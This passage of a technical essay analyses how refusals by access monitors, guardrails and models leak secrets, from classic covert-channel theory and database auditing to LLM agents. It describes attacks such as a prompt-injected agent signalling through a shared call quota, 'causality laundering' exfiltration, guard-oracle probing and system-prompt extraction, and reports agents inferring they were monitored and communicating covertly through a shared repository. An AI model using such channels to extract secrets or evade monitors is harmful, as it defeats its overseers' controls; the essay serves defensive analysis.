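The encryption key is a short message whose value does not depend on its length. Moskowitz and Kang, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, argued that capacity can be the wrong measure for such messages altogether. They described a noiseless channel that becomes slower with each use. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and the nth takes 2ⁿ⁻¹. The first n bits take 2ⁿ − 1 ticks in total, so the capacity is

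C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0, as n → ∞.

One example channel has zero capacity, yet its sender can pass any four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. A second channel also has zero capacity, though it carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards.

Both results follow from the definition of capacity as a long-run rate, which suits long files sent over a long time. The guide had already described part of this problem in its discussion of transient channels, which transfer a fixed amount of data and then cease to exist. It says that capacity calculations don't normally apply to these channels, but that they are a real threat if the amount is large. Moskowitz and Kang argue that even a small amount can be too much.

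They proposed a "small message criterion" to be used alongside capacity. For a particular system, it would specify how much covert leakage is tolerable in terms of three values:

- the length of the message in bits;
- the time it takes to send;
- the fidelity with which it arrives, since a sufficiently garbled message may no longer be a threat.

Moskowitz and Kang did not set these values, so their criterion only lists what must be specified before it can be used as a test. They suggested that an organization could tighten the values as its data became more sensitive.

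Their examples are somewhat artificial, because both channels change as the programs use them. If the durations stay the same, as in Millen's method, the number of bits a sender can pass in time t is close to Ct even for fairly short messages, so dividing 64 bits by the bandwidth gives a reasonable estimate of the time needed to send the key. But real channels could also slow down or stop. A system that doubled the waiting time after every failed attempt would behave much like the first example.

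The objection is strongest when the secret is a single bit, such as whether the colleague in the office example has a disciplinary record. One lookup reveals the whole secret to the agent, but the long-run leakage rate is still zero.

### Current official requirements

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of security measures, or controls, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for government and other computer systems. Its fifth revision, from 2020, still includes covert-channel analysis, as control SC-31. An organization that adopts the control has to identify the communications within a system that could serve as covert storage or timing channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. NIST considers the analysis worthwhile where information might cross between security domains without authorization,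 as in multilevel systems or systems that hold export-controlled data and connect to outside networks.

Three optional enhancements go further. An organization can:

1. test some of the channels to find out which ones an attacker could exploit;
2. reduce the maximum bandwidth to values that it chooses itself;
3. measure the bandwidth of some channels in the environment where the system operates.

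NIST sets no counterpart to the Orange Book's 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second. The guide's two examples support leaving the limit to each organization, but an organization can then choose a very generous one. The third enhancement partly departs from the no-noise rule, since measurements in normal operation include the effects of other users. NIST includes it because bandwidth in operation may differ significantly from bandwidth in a laboratory, and because organizations need to know how much could leak before it harms their work. A laboratory without other users is still the better place to look for the maximum.

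An organization can also meet any of NIST's baselines without looking for covert channels. The baselines are starting sets of controls for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an entry in an online reference to the catalogue, shows that the control belongs to none of the three. NIST's August 2025 update added and revised several other controls but left SC-31 unchanged.

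The catalogue addresses refusals more directly in an enhancement to its control on network boundaries. The enhancement calls for organizations to disable feedback to senders when a message fails a format check, because the feedback could give an attacker information not otherwise available. This is the opposite of the usual advice for agent tools.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes a planned series of overlays, which adapt the catalogue's controls to a particular kind of system. The proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents. SC-31 is in no baseline, so it will apply to an agent only if an overlay or the organization running the agent adds it.

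## When does a refusal depend on the data it protects?

Capacity matters only if a channel exists. Most cases can be settled by varying the secret, while holding fixed the request and everything else the requester can see or influence, and comparing the responses. A refusal can carry information about the secret if some change to the secret changes the response; otherwise, it reveals nothing about the secret. The comparison has to cover all of the denial feedback, because two refusals with the same wording may still differ in their error codes or delays.

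A log of past refusals usually cannot show whether a refusal depended on the protected data, because it records only what happened with the data as it was. The analyst has to run the monitor on altered data or work out from its code how it would have responded to different data.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave this idea a formal definition. They modelled a system as a machine with a state. Users issue commands that change the state, and an output function determines what each user sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, out(w, u) what user *u* sees after it, and purge(w, G) the same sequence without the commands of a group of users G. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

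out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u), for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

With high as G and low as G′, low sees exactly what it would have seen if high had never done anything.

The definition also covers stored secrets, because someone on the high side had to store them. If we delete the personnel department's command that created a colleague's disciplinary record, the office agent's lookup must still return the same response, even though the record no longer exists. In Goguen and Meseguer's first example, which is similar, a file does not exist at the start, and the users who can create it do not interfere with *u*. The system will then always report to *u* that the file doesn't exist, whatever those users have done.

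Multilevel security then means that, for every pair of levels x > x′, users at level x or above must not interfere with users at level x′ or below. This rules out interference by any means, not just through reads and writes, so Lampson's file trick violates the condition even though both programs obey the access rules.

However, a proof of noninterference applies only to the system as modeled. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the output function includes everything the system tells its users, so an analyst who leaves out response times can prove a system secure even though it has a timing channel. The two also set aside inference, in which someone works out a forbidden fact from information they are allowed to have.

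### Millen's theorem

Noninterference says nothing about bits. Millen supplied the connection in 1987. Divide time into trials, each ending when low receives an output Y. Let X be the sequence of high's inputs during the trial and V the sequence of everyone else's, including low's own. Millen proved that

if X does not interfere with Y, and X and V are independent, then I(X;Y) = 0.

The proof is short. Under noninterference, deleting high's inputs makes no difference to the output, so Y depends on V alone. For any values x and y,

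Pr[Y = y and X = x] = Σ Pr[V = v and X = x], over all v that produce the output y

= Σ Pr[V = v] · Pr[X = x], over the same v

= Pr[Y = y] · Pr[X = x].

The second step uses the independence of X and V. The result means that X and Y are also independent, so their mutual information is zero.

Without the independence condition, the theorem would fail for reasons unrelated to the machine. For example, a manager might cancel a colleague's client meetings whenever the personnel department opens a disciplinary record. The agent could then learn something about the record from the shared calendar even if the monitor answered every lookup identically, so no change to the monitor would stop the leak.

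The converse of the theorem is false, as Millen showed with a machine that stores a single bit. Every input from any user flips the bit, and low can see it. High clearly interferes with low. But if the other users' inputs are as likely to be odd in number as even, and low does not know which, the bit reveals nothing about high. If *q* is the probability that their number is even, the capacity is

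C = 1 − H(q) bits per trial,

where H(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *q*. The capacity is zero at q = 0.5, about 0.53 bits at q = 0.9, and a full bit if the number is always even.

Millen called noninterference pessimistic because it implicitly assumes that an attacker may know or control all the other inputs. This assumption seems reasonable for an agent, since an outsider who can plant text in its incoming email may influence much of what it does.

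### The three refusals again

The office agent's three refusals give different results when we vary the data behind them.

Changing the planning document's text without changing its label does not change the response, so the refusal reveals only policy. But if a scanner sets the label based on the text, changing the text can change the response, even though the monitor never opens the document. An analyst therefore has to check what determines the label as well as what the monitor reads.

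Deleting the disciplinary record changes the response to the agent's lookup, but rewriting its contents does not, so the response reveals only whether the record exists. If the monitor first compared the agent's clearance with a label on the whole personnel system, it would refuse before looking up the record, and the response would be the same whether or not the record existed.

In the expense check, changing the secret limit can change the response. A $900 claim succeeds if the limit is $1,000 and fails if it is $800. More generally, a decision based on content divides the possible secrets into those that lead to a refusal and those that don't, and a prober who can vary the request can move the dividing line. The channel's capacity limits how many bits a series of such probes can extract.

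### Refusals that depend on earlier answers

Some requests are harmless alone but become harmful after certain others. Database researchers studied this problem for statistical databases, which release totals, maxima and similar figures but are meant to hide individual values. An auditor, the counterpart of a monitor, refuses a query if the true answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal someone's value.

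Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) showed in *Simulatable auditing* that this is not safe. They titled the later journal version *Denials leak information* (2013). Shmatikov gives an example, which he credits to Nissim, in his lecture slides *Query Auditing*. A database holds three real numbers. A user asks for their sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the maximum, and the auditor refuses.

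The maximum cannot be below 5, because the sum would then be less than 15. If it were above 5, the user could not work out any single value from it, and the auditor would have answered. The refusal was meant to protect the values, but it lets the user infer that the maximum is exactly 5 and that all three numbers are therefore 5.

In Shmatikov's other example, a refusal becomes dangerous only when combined with a later answer. Suppose each value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must prevent anyone from narrowing a value to a range one unit wide. A user asks for d₁ + d₂, and the auditor refuses. Both values must then be between 0 and 1, or both between 99 and 100. The user next asks for d₂ + d₃. The auditor considers only the answers it has given, and it has given none, so it replies "50". Since d₂ can't be more than 50, d₁ and d₂ are between 0 and 1, and d₃ is between 49 and 50.

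Earlier researchers had overlooked the information in refusals. According to Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, an attacker could use some of those researchers' auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

### Simulatable decisions

The remedy is to make the auditor's decisions predictable. Let q₁, …, qₜ be the queries so far, a₁, …, aₜ the responses, and qₜ₊₁ the new query. An auditor is simulatable if someone who has only this information, and no access to the data, could reproduce its decision to answer or refuse. If the auditor makes random choices, the simulator must reproduce their probabilities. Writing *d* for the data and *D* for the decision,

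I(d; D | q₁, …, qₜ₊₁, a₁, …, aₜ) = 0.

An auditor can keep its refusals from depending on the real data by considering every data set that fits the earlier answers, and refusing if the answer for any of them would reveal a value. In the first example, the values 5, 5 and 5 fit the sum of 15, and a maximum of 5 would reveal all three. The auditor therefore refuses to give the maximum even when the real values are 1, 4 and 10 and the answer would be harmless. The user can predict the refusal, so learns nothing from it.

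Simulatability is a weaker requirement than noninterference. A statistical database could never meet noninterference, because its purpose is to release some facts about protected data. Simulatability allows the answers and requires only that the choice between answering and refusing reveal nothing beyond what the answers reveal. Whether the answers themselves are safe depends on what counts as a breach. If only learning an exact value counts, an auditor may let a user narrow someone's salary to within a dollar. Kenthapadi's thesis therefore adds a probabilistic definition that covers partial disclosure.

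Simulatable auditing can also make a database useless. Suppose that every value is 0 or 1 and a user asks for the sum of a group. A sum equal to the size of the group would show that every value in it is 1. Before any queries, that result is always possible, so a simulatable auditor that protects exact values must refuse every first sum. Shmatikov notes that this kind of problem seems to call for an auditor that considers the actual values, but such an auditor's refusals can leak information about those values.

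The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* describe the same flaw and remedy in a system that tracks an attacker's beliefs as probabilities. The first proposal is to refuse a query if the answer would make the attacker assign a probability above 15% to the actual secret. Suppose a person's age is equally likely to be any of twenty values, and the attacker asks whether it is one of the highest five. A "yes" would raise the probability of the true age to 20%, and a "no" to only about 7%. A system that checks only the actual age therefore refuses only when the true answer is "yes", so the refusal reveals the answer. The remedy is to check the limit for every possible secret.

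### Random extra refusals

It is tempting to hide the telling refusals among random ones instead. Suppose that one colleague in a hundred has a disciplinary record. The monitor refuses every lookup of an existing record and also refuses one in ten of the others at random. After *k* refusals of the same lookup, the probability that the record exists is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ᵏ).

The first refusal raises the probability that a record exists from 1% to about 9%, and the third raises it to 91%. A "not found" answer at any point shows that there is no record.

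The monitor could store its random choices and give the same response whenever a question is repeated. This stops the simplest attack, but recognizing the same question in a different form can be difficult. Even if it succeeds, the first refusal still makes the record nine times as likely as before. Random refusals reveal nothing only if the monitor refuses harmless lookups as often as the others. In this example it would have to refuse all of them, as a simulatable monitor does.

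The auditor in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) instead works out everything a refusal reveals and uses that, along with the earlier answers, to evaluate each new query. In the example with d₁ + d₂, it would record that both values are near 0 or both near 100, and could detect that the second answer would be dangerous. Recording what past refusals revealed would not be enough in the example with the maximum, because the first refusal does the damage. An auditor would have to work out what that refusal would reveal before issuing it.

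### Controlled query evaluation

In *Answering Queries without Revealing Secrets* (1983), Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied refusals in databases of logical facts. Joachim Biskup, Piero Bonatti and others later developed this work under the name controlled query evaluation. A component called the censor keeps a log of what the user is assumed to know and checks whether adding an answer to the log would imply a secret.

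*Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) brought several versions of the problem into one framework. They differ in what kind of secret the policy protects, whether the user knows the policy, and whether the censor refuses, lies or does both. The user's knowledge of the policy matters a great deal, because someone who doesn't know what is secret can infer less from a refusal. For one case where the user doesn't know the policy, *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) found that refusal could protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers.

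Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* makes the more cautious assumption that the user knows both the list of secrets and the censor's algorithm. It covers "potential secrets", statements that need protection only if they are true. For example, "This colleague has a disciplinary record" is a potential secret because revealing that someone has a clean file usually does no harm. If the censor refused only when the record existed, the user could infer from the refusal that it did, which Biskup and Weibert call a meta inference. If the database can answer every query with "true" or "false", the censor has to refuse whenever either answer would reveal a secret, regardless of which is correct. Its decision then depends only on the query, the policy and the log, so a user who knows these can predict it. This is essentially the rule that Kenthapadi and colleagues applied to statistical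 queries.

A database with gaps has a third possible answer, "don't know". Biskup and Weibert's censor for this case works as follows:

| Answers that would reveal a secret | Statement is true | Statement is false | Database has no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" and "no" | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Only "yes" | Refuse | "No" | Refuse |
| Only "no" | "Yes" | Refuse | Refuse |
| Neither | "Yes" | "No" | "Don't know" |

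The three refusals in the last column are there only to prevent meta inferences, and Biskup and Weibert show that a safe censor needs all three. A user who gets a refusal in the second row learns only that either the statement is true or the database has no information about it. The censor can therefore answer "no" when the statement is false, which would be unsafe in a complete database.

Biskup and Weibert prove that this censor preserves confidentiality, provided that the user starts out knowing none of the secrets and believing nothing that contradicts the database. Confidentiality here means that for every potential secret, another possible database in which that secret is not true would have produced the same responses. The user can therefore never be certain that a secret is true, but may be almost certain.

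One of their examples is a database of job applicants' illnesses, with AIDS and cancer as potential secrets. It records that one applicant has cancer and does not have AIDS. If an employer asks about each, the censor answers "no" for AIDS and refuses for cancer. The employer can't rule out that the database has no information on cancer, so the censor meets the definition. But suppose the database records cancer for 2% of applicants and has no information for only 0.1%. The refusal then raises the probability of recorded cancer from 2% to about 95%. Millen's theorem would not allow this, because with zero mutual information the refusal would not change the probability.

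Later work kept the idea of an indistinguishable alternative. In *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability (extended version)* (2020), the censor must answer every query as it would on some database without confidential data. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) describes a method that preserves confidentiality in this sense for yes-or-no queries built with "and", but not when users can also join those queries with "or". Pappachan's *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* uses a stricter standard, "full deniability", under which query answers must not reveal anything about the sensitive data, even through known dependencies between pieces of data.

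All these guarantees rest on assumptions about the attacker. In *A False Sense of Security (Extended Abstract)*, Bonatti (2023) found vulnerabilities in several recent methods and attributed them partly to a lack of detail about who the attacker is. The censor's log is an obvious weak point because it contains what the designer thinks the user knows. A user who knows one more fact may be able to draw an inference the censor did not check.

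### Probing an authorization policy

An access policy can itself contain secrets. Moritz Becker studied this problem in *Information Flow in Credential Systems* (2010), for services that let users submit signed statements, called credentials, with a request. The service checks whether the credentials and its own policy together justify access.

Suppose a service lets Eve decide who may read her notes, and its policy includes confidential facts about employees. Eve signs a statement that Carol may read the notes if Bob has a disciplinary record. Carol, her accomplice, submits it and asks for the notes. If the service grants the request, they learn that Bob has a record, and if it refuses, they learn that it has no such fact on file, though neither of them asked to see anything about Bob. Becker called such attempts probing attacks and adapted two properties, noninterference and opacity, to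 policies of this kind. A fact is opaque if some other policy, in which the fact is false, would give the same responses to all the attacker's probes.

Becker and Masoud Koleini then gave a method for deciding whether an attacker can discover a confidential fact from policies written in Datalog, a simple logical language for facts and rules, in *Opacity Analysis in Trust Management Systems* (2011). Like Biskup and Weibert's definition, opacity means the attacker can't be certain of the fact, but may still be able to make a very good guess. The result also holds only for the credentials that the analyst assumes the attacker can submit.

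Eve has more freedom than the office agent, which can vary only the amount in the expense check. A tool that accepts arbitrary search filters would give an agent freedom similar to Eve's if the monitor evaluates the filter on protected fields before deciding whether to refuse.

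## Do an agent's refused tool calls form a covert channel, and has leakage been shown?

The National Computer Security Center guide's three-part description of a covert channel (a variable, operations that alter it and operations that view it) also fits a tool-calling agent. The variable is anything the monitor's response depends on, such as a lock, a permission or the existence of a record. People and programs on the high side alter it, for instance by taking the lock or changing the permission. The agent views it by making a tool call and seeing whether the monitor refuses.

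The guide's examples all have a sender that alters the variable in order to pass a message. An agent can also learn something from a refusal when nobody is trying to tell it anything, so it helps to separate three situations:

| Situation | Variable | Who alters it | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating agents | A lock, permission or shared quota | A high agent, to send a message | Anything the high agent chooses to send |
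| Stored secret | Whether a disciplinary record exists | The personnel department, in its normal work | Whether the record exists |
| Confidential policy | The limit on expense claims | An administrator | The limit |

### Cooperating agents

Suppose the company in the office example also has a personnel agent that can read disciplinary records, and an attacker has taken control of it through a prompt injection. The monitor stops this agent from writing anything the office agent can read, but the two agents share an allowance of sixty calls a minute to a translation service. The personnel agent sends a 1 by using up the allowance and a 0 by making no calls. The office agent then tries to translate a word and records a 1 if the monitor refuses the call, or a 0 if it allows it.

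This is a covert channel in the strict sense, and it works like the inode-table channel in Secure Xenix. Giving each agent its own allowance of calls would close it, but some calls would go unused.

The high agent could instead use a lock, a permission or a label, if the monitor lets it change one that affects the office agent's calls. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement, six of which only reclassified a data field. All six changed what the system authorized, although the policy's text stayed the same. An agent that may reclassify fields therefore has an altering operation, even if it can't edit the policy.

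Some evidence suggests that agents will find shared variables on their own. OpenAI reported in 2026 that agents in its internal evaluations had unexpectedly communicated with each other through a shared software repository, though they were allowed to use the repository and did not communicate through refused calls.

### Secrets without a sender

When the office agent looks up a colleague's disciplinary record, information can leak without the personnel department sending it a message. Security researchers often call this kind of leak a side channel, and database researchers call it inference. The Orange Book's definition of a covert channel requires a process that transfers information, which seems to exclude this leak, but a broader definition covers any path that breaches the policy and so includes it.

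Database developers use "covert channel" in the broader sense. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, can hide some rows of a table from some users, but its check for duplicate keys still covers the hidden rows. If a user tries to add a row whose key is already in a hidden row, the database refuses, and the user learns that the hidden row exists. The PostgreSQL manual's chapter on this feature, *Row Security Policies*, warns of "covert channel" leaks through such checks, even though no one is deliberately sending information.

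In a 2013 reply on the developers' mailing list, a PostgreSQL developer called the leak unavoidable in principle but minor, because an attacker must either already know the value or try every possible one. The developer suggested not using confidential values as keys. The argument is weaker for agents, which can easily try a long list of values.

Much more can leak when there is a sender. A hostile personnel agent could send the full text of a disciplinary record through the translation allowance, even though the allowance is unrelated to the record. Without a sender, the office agent's lookup can reveal only whether the record exists.

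### Disclosure of the policy

A refusal can also reveal the rule behind it. This is often harmless, because many policies are public or easy to guess. It matters if the rule contains a confidential value, like the expense limit, or if an attacker can use it to find a request that the monitor will allow.

Researchers have studied such leakage mainly in guardrails, filters that check the text going into or out of a language model. According to *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), outsiders with modest resources can closely approximate a guardrail's policy from its responses. Chinaei also cites experiments by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred from blocked actions alone that they were being monitored.

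Refusals can leak information without revealing protected data. For example, if a monitor refuses every path on a fixed list, a patient prober will eventually learn the list, but not what is in the files.

### Stored signals and delays

In all these examples, the refusal works as a storage channel, because the lock, record or limit persists until someone changes it. The refusal also remains in the agent's context, where it can influence later steps.

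Timing carries the signal when the monitor gives the same refusal in every case but takes longer in some. For example, a monitor might answer every lookup with "not available" but load and check a label only if it finds a record. The agent can still learn from the delay whether the record exists.

A language model receives text, which does not by itself show how long a tool took to reply. To use the delay, the agent would need timestamps in the tool results or a tool that can run and time other calls. A user or outsider who watches the agent's replies can time them, but the measurement would also include the time the model takes to write, which varies.

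Recent designs for agents consider covert channels, but with the agent as the sender. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lists four channels that its controls would leave open. An agent could signal through the time between its calls, the size of its outputs, whether it makes a call at all, or its choice among several acceptable wordings. The list does not include refusals, where the agent is the receiver. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) draws explicitly on the covert-channel analysis of the 1980s, but it also monitors only what leaves the agent.

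### Why look for covert channels if the agent can leak openly?

Gligor calls covert channels irrelevant under discretionary policies, in which file owners decide who may read their files, because a hostile program can leak information openly. A Trojan horse in a personnel officer's text editor can copy a disciplinary record into a file that everyone can read, and the operating system can't distinguish this from a legitimate decision to share it. So there is little point in stopping the same program from signalling through locks.

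This objection applies to many agents. If the personnel agent can read disciplinary records and send email to anyone, an attacker can use a prompt injection to tell it to send the record. Developers may create this situation unintentionally. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three agent toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, to see whether they check authorization again for each call, with its actual arguments, before running it. It found that common defaults treat an agent as authorized to use any tool made available to it. A company with such a deployment should close the open paths before it worries about translation allowances.

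However, the objection assumes that a hostile program can already read the secret. The compromised personnel agent can, but the office agent has no access to disciplinary records and so can't email them to anyone. If nothing on the high side is hostile, the refused lookup may be the only way for the office agent to learn that the record exists. Gligor's argument is therefore a reason to disregard channels between cooperating agents under a discretionary policy, but not a refusal that reveals a stored secret.

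It also doesn't apply where the policy binds the agent whatever its user wants. AWS's gateway is outside the agent's code and enforces rules the agent can't change, which is the first requirement for a mandatory policy. The second is that the rules control where information goes after the agent reads it. A gateway that checks each call separately may allow the personnel agent to read a record and then allow it to send an email, leaving the open path in place. Lee and Lee, who propose binding agents to policies that only humans can approve, acknowledge this gap in their own system, which evaluates one action at a time and doesn't address forbidden results assembled from permitted steps.

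A full covert-channel analysis is therefore worth the effort mainly for agents under mandatory rules that also track information. But it is worth checking what refusals reveal about stored secrets in any deployment where the agent is denied something.

### Causality laundering

Chinaei gave the best-known account of leaks through refused tool calls in April 2026, under the name "causality laundering". An attacker gets an agent to try a protected action, the agent learns something from the denial, and a later tool call that looks harmless sends the information out. By Chinaei's definition, an attack of this kind occurs when:

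1. the enforcement layer denies an action;
2. a later action has an observable side effect, such as sending data to an outside recipient;
3. no data returned by a successful tool call connects the two actions;
4. the denial influences the later action, which means the agent would have behaved differently if it had not tried the first action or had not seen the denial.

The third condition explains why ordinary data tracking misses the attack. This tracking labels the data a tool returns and follows the label through later calls, but a denied call returns no data to label.

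Chinaei describes three variants. In *denial inference exfiltration*, one refused probe reveals a small fact and the agent sends it out immediately. In *multi-probe fingerprinting*, the agent tries many files or services and sends out the pattern of refusals, which can show what the system protects. In *laundered composition*, the agent passes the result through a permitted tool before sending it out. It might use a calculator to turn "refused" into a number and include the number in a message.

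In the main example, a prompt injection directs an agent to steal `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux systems store hashed passwords. The monitor blocks the agent from reading it. The agent then reports by email that the file exists, which Chinaei says it can infer from a "permission denied" error.

But this inference does not work with the monitor in the example. The monitor refuses any call whose path matches its list of protected patterns, which includes `/etc/shadow`. It does not forward refused calls, so nothing looks for the file. The response would be the same on a machine without the file, so the refusal reveals only that the path is on the list, not whether the file exists.

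The statement in the email would still be true on almost every Linux machine, but the agent could have sent it without trying to read anything. The list also covers the folder where users of Amazon's cloud keep their access keys, and many machines don't have that folder. An agent that drew the same conclusion from a refusal there could easily be wrong.

The example would work if the refusal came from an operating system that looked for the file first and returned a different error when it was missing.

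The definition has the same weakness, because its fourth condition requires the denial to influence the agent but not to depend on protected data. If the office agent gets a refusal that was certain in advance and emails its user that it couldn't open the file, all four conditions are met but nothing leaks. The definition also leaves out some real leaks, since it starts with a denied action. An allowed expense claim, for example, also reveals something about the limit to the agent.

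Chinaei classifies causality laundering as a storage channel in which the agent's own history is the shared state. This describes how the information gets from the refusal to the later email. But the information can reach the agent only if a variable on the high side changes the response, and the `/etc/shadow` example has no such variable.

The pattern is still plausible where the refusal does depend on the secret. But Chinaei's tests don't show an agent carrying it out, because they run scripted tool calls against ARM, the monitor Chinaei proposes, with no language model to draw the inference.

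### A leak through refusals in ServiceNow

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured what a language-model agent learns when a monitor refuses its tool calls because of protected data. The best-documented leak from access refusals comes from ordinary business software.

Varonis' *Count(er) Strike* (2025) describes a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that many large companies use for technical support and HR. ServiceNow refused access in two ways. A user without the required role saw only a security message. A user who had the role but failed a condition on the data saw a page that hid the records but showed how many there were.

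The first refusal depended only on the user's role. The second also depended on the records. Because users could filter a list by the contents of its fields, the count revealed information about data they weren't allowed to see. Varonis, a data-security company, showed that a user with very limited access could recover protected data this way, including credentials for production servers. The flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-3648*, confirms that users could infer data they weren't meant to access.

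According to Varonis, the flaw could have affected hundreds of tables in every ServiceNow installation. Varonis reported it in February 2024, and ServiceNow issued a security update in May 2025. Varonis did not know of anyone exploiting the flaw before then.

An agent using an ordinary ServiceNow account would presumably have received the same counts. The case also confirms the concern about tools that accept arbitrary search filters, because a user could work out what hidden records contained by filtering them and seeing how many matched.

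### Guards that answer questions

A guard that checks a model's replies can cause a similar leak. *Block Means Yes*, Suto's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026, describes a model that can see secrets in its prompt, tools or documents, and a guard that blocks any reply that would reveal them. An attacker who can influence the replies can choose a yes-or-no question about the secret and make the guard's decision depend on the answer. Each decision to block or allow then gives the attacker one bit. This can happen even when the guard works correctly and its own policy doesn't contain the secret.

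Suto compares this to a padding oracle, an older attack that uses a server's error messages to decrypt data. The poster's abstract supports the mechanism but gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how well the mechanism works in practice.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and Carlini, 2023) showed an earlier leak through a different kind of filter, one that stops a language model from repeating its training data. Attackers could exploit the filter itself to obtain private keys contained in the training data, even if the model had not memorized them.

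In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that compared every reply with the known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense eventually failed. The evaluation measured whether a secret got through in a reply, not what an attacker could infer from the blocked replies. The paper attributes the result partly to the filter being deterministic. Determinism also makes the filter's decisions easier for an attacker to interpret, because the same reply always gets the same decision.

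### Refusals by the model itself

The clearest measurements concern model refusals. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave models a random 16-character code in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and told them to protect it. In a small side experiment, they asked three models to repeat a list of three-character strings. Some lists contained a fragment of the code, some contained the same fragment in lower case, and some contained neither. There were 20 trials of each kind per model:

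| Model | Refusals without the fragment | With the fragment | With the fragment in lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Pro | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For two of the models, a refusal was strong evidence that the list contained part of the code. Compliance was much weaker evidence of the opposite. If a fragment has a 50% chance of being in the code, one compliant reply from DeepSeek's model lowers that chance to about 33%. MiMo sometimes left out only the matching string and explained that it overlapped with confidential information.

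The samples are small, so even a model that refused none of 20 lists could have a true refusal rate as high as about 14%. Serpa and colleagues also used a single code and varied the request, whereas a stricter test would send the same list to models with different codes. The tests used chat requests rather than tool calls, so they show that a model's refusal can depend on a secret in its context, but they provide no evidence about monitors.

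A model can also leak a secret in the wording of a refusal. Lee and Lee found that 27 of 52 leaked answers were refusals that quoted the protected value. These refusals disclose the value openly, so no one has to infer it.

Other refusals reveal only that a secret exists. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number. Some models denied having a secret, while others acknowledged having confidential instructions. The paper didn't compare these responses with those of models that had no secret, so it can't show how much an observer could learn from the difference.

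### Telling monitor refusals from model refusals

Knowing which component refused helps an outsider who wants to learn about data that only the monitor has consulted, because the outsider can then ignore the model's own refusals as noise. The agent itself can usually tell which component refused, because a monitor's denial normally arrives as a tool result.

Outsiders can often tell guardrail blocks from model refusals. Using only what a caller can observe, Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, detected with 100% accuracy whether a system had a guardrail. They then told the two apart on new prompts with an average F1 score of 98%. F1 combines the share of suspected blocks that were real with the share of real blocks that were found.

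Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary from the company that carried out the research with Lancaster University, reports tests on 162 combinations of nine guardrails, six ways of presenting a block and three language models. The tests needed only 40 prompts per system. The most reliable signals were the wording of the response and technical details such as status codes. Timing provided some support but also produced false positives, because a model without a guardrail sometimes writes a shorter answer to a malicious prompt.

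A fixed block message makes it trivial to tell a guard's blocks from the model's own refusals. In the experiments in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the guard replaced the model's response with the same string whenever it blocked a prompt, so the researchers could separate the two exactly. An outsider who had learned the string could do the same. When the guard read the attacks in their encoded form, it was responsible for only 41% to 45% of the refusals. Without a way to separate them, more than half of the refusals in that setting would have been noise to someone studying the guard.

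Both studies used prompts that guardrails are meant to block, not tool calls refused because of protected data. They show that an outsider can identify a monitor's refusal, which makes a leak easier to exploit if the refusal depends on a secret.

### What leakage tests count

Many agents find information by searching a collection of documents, and researchers have measured how well these systems enforce permissions. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of this work, cites a study in which systems that retrieved documents before checking permissions exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of basic queries. In another study, moving the check into the database reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Both figures measure exposed content, so a system could score zero and still let a user tell a forbidden document from one that doesn't exist.

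Tests of a model's final response to the user have the same limitation. *Permit* (2026), which proposes a way to build permissions into a model, counts a response as a leak if it contains text matching a forbidden field. "I can't tell you about that diagnosis" would pass, although it suggests that there is a diagnosis.

*MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants that remember facts about their owners, comes closer to measuring leaks through refusals. It tests whether an assistant withholds protected facts from people who shouldn't have them, and it labels "don't know" and "refuse" as different responses. But the main score depends only on whether the secret appeared, so both count as successes. Assistants that were apparently being discreet often didn't have the fact available. With one search method, the relevant conversation was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of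 the 73 protected questions.

An assistant that refused whenever it found a protected fact, and answered "don't know" whenever it didn't, would never disclose a secret in this sense, but its refusals would show anyone who asked which protected facts were in its memory. Researchers could use the benchmark's labels to detect this by deleting each protected fact, asking the same question again, and comparing how often the assistant refused before and after.

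## How much can refusals leak at most?

An analyst can calculate an upper limit on how much an agent can learn from a monitor's refusals without running the agent. Under certain conditions, the limit depends only on how many different responses the agent can tell apart and how many calls it can make.

### Counting the responses

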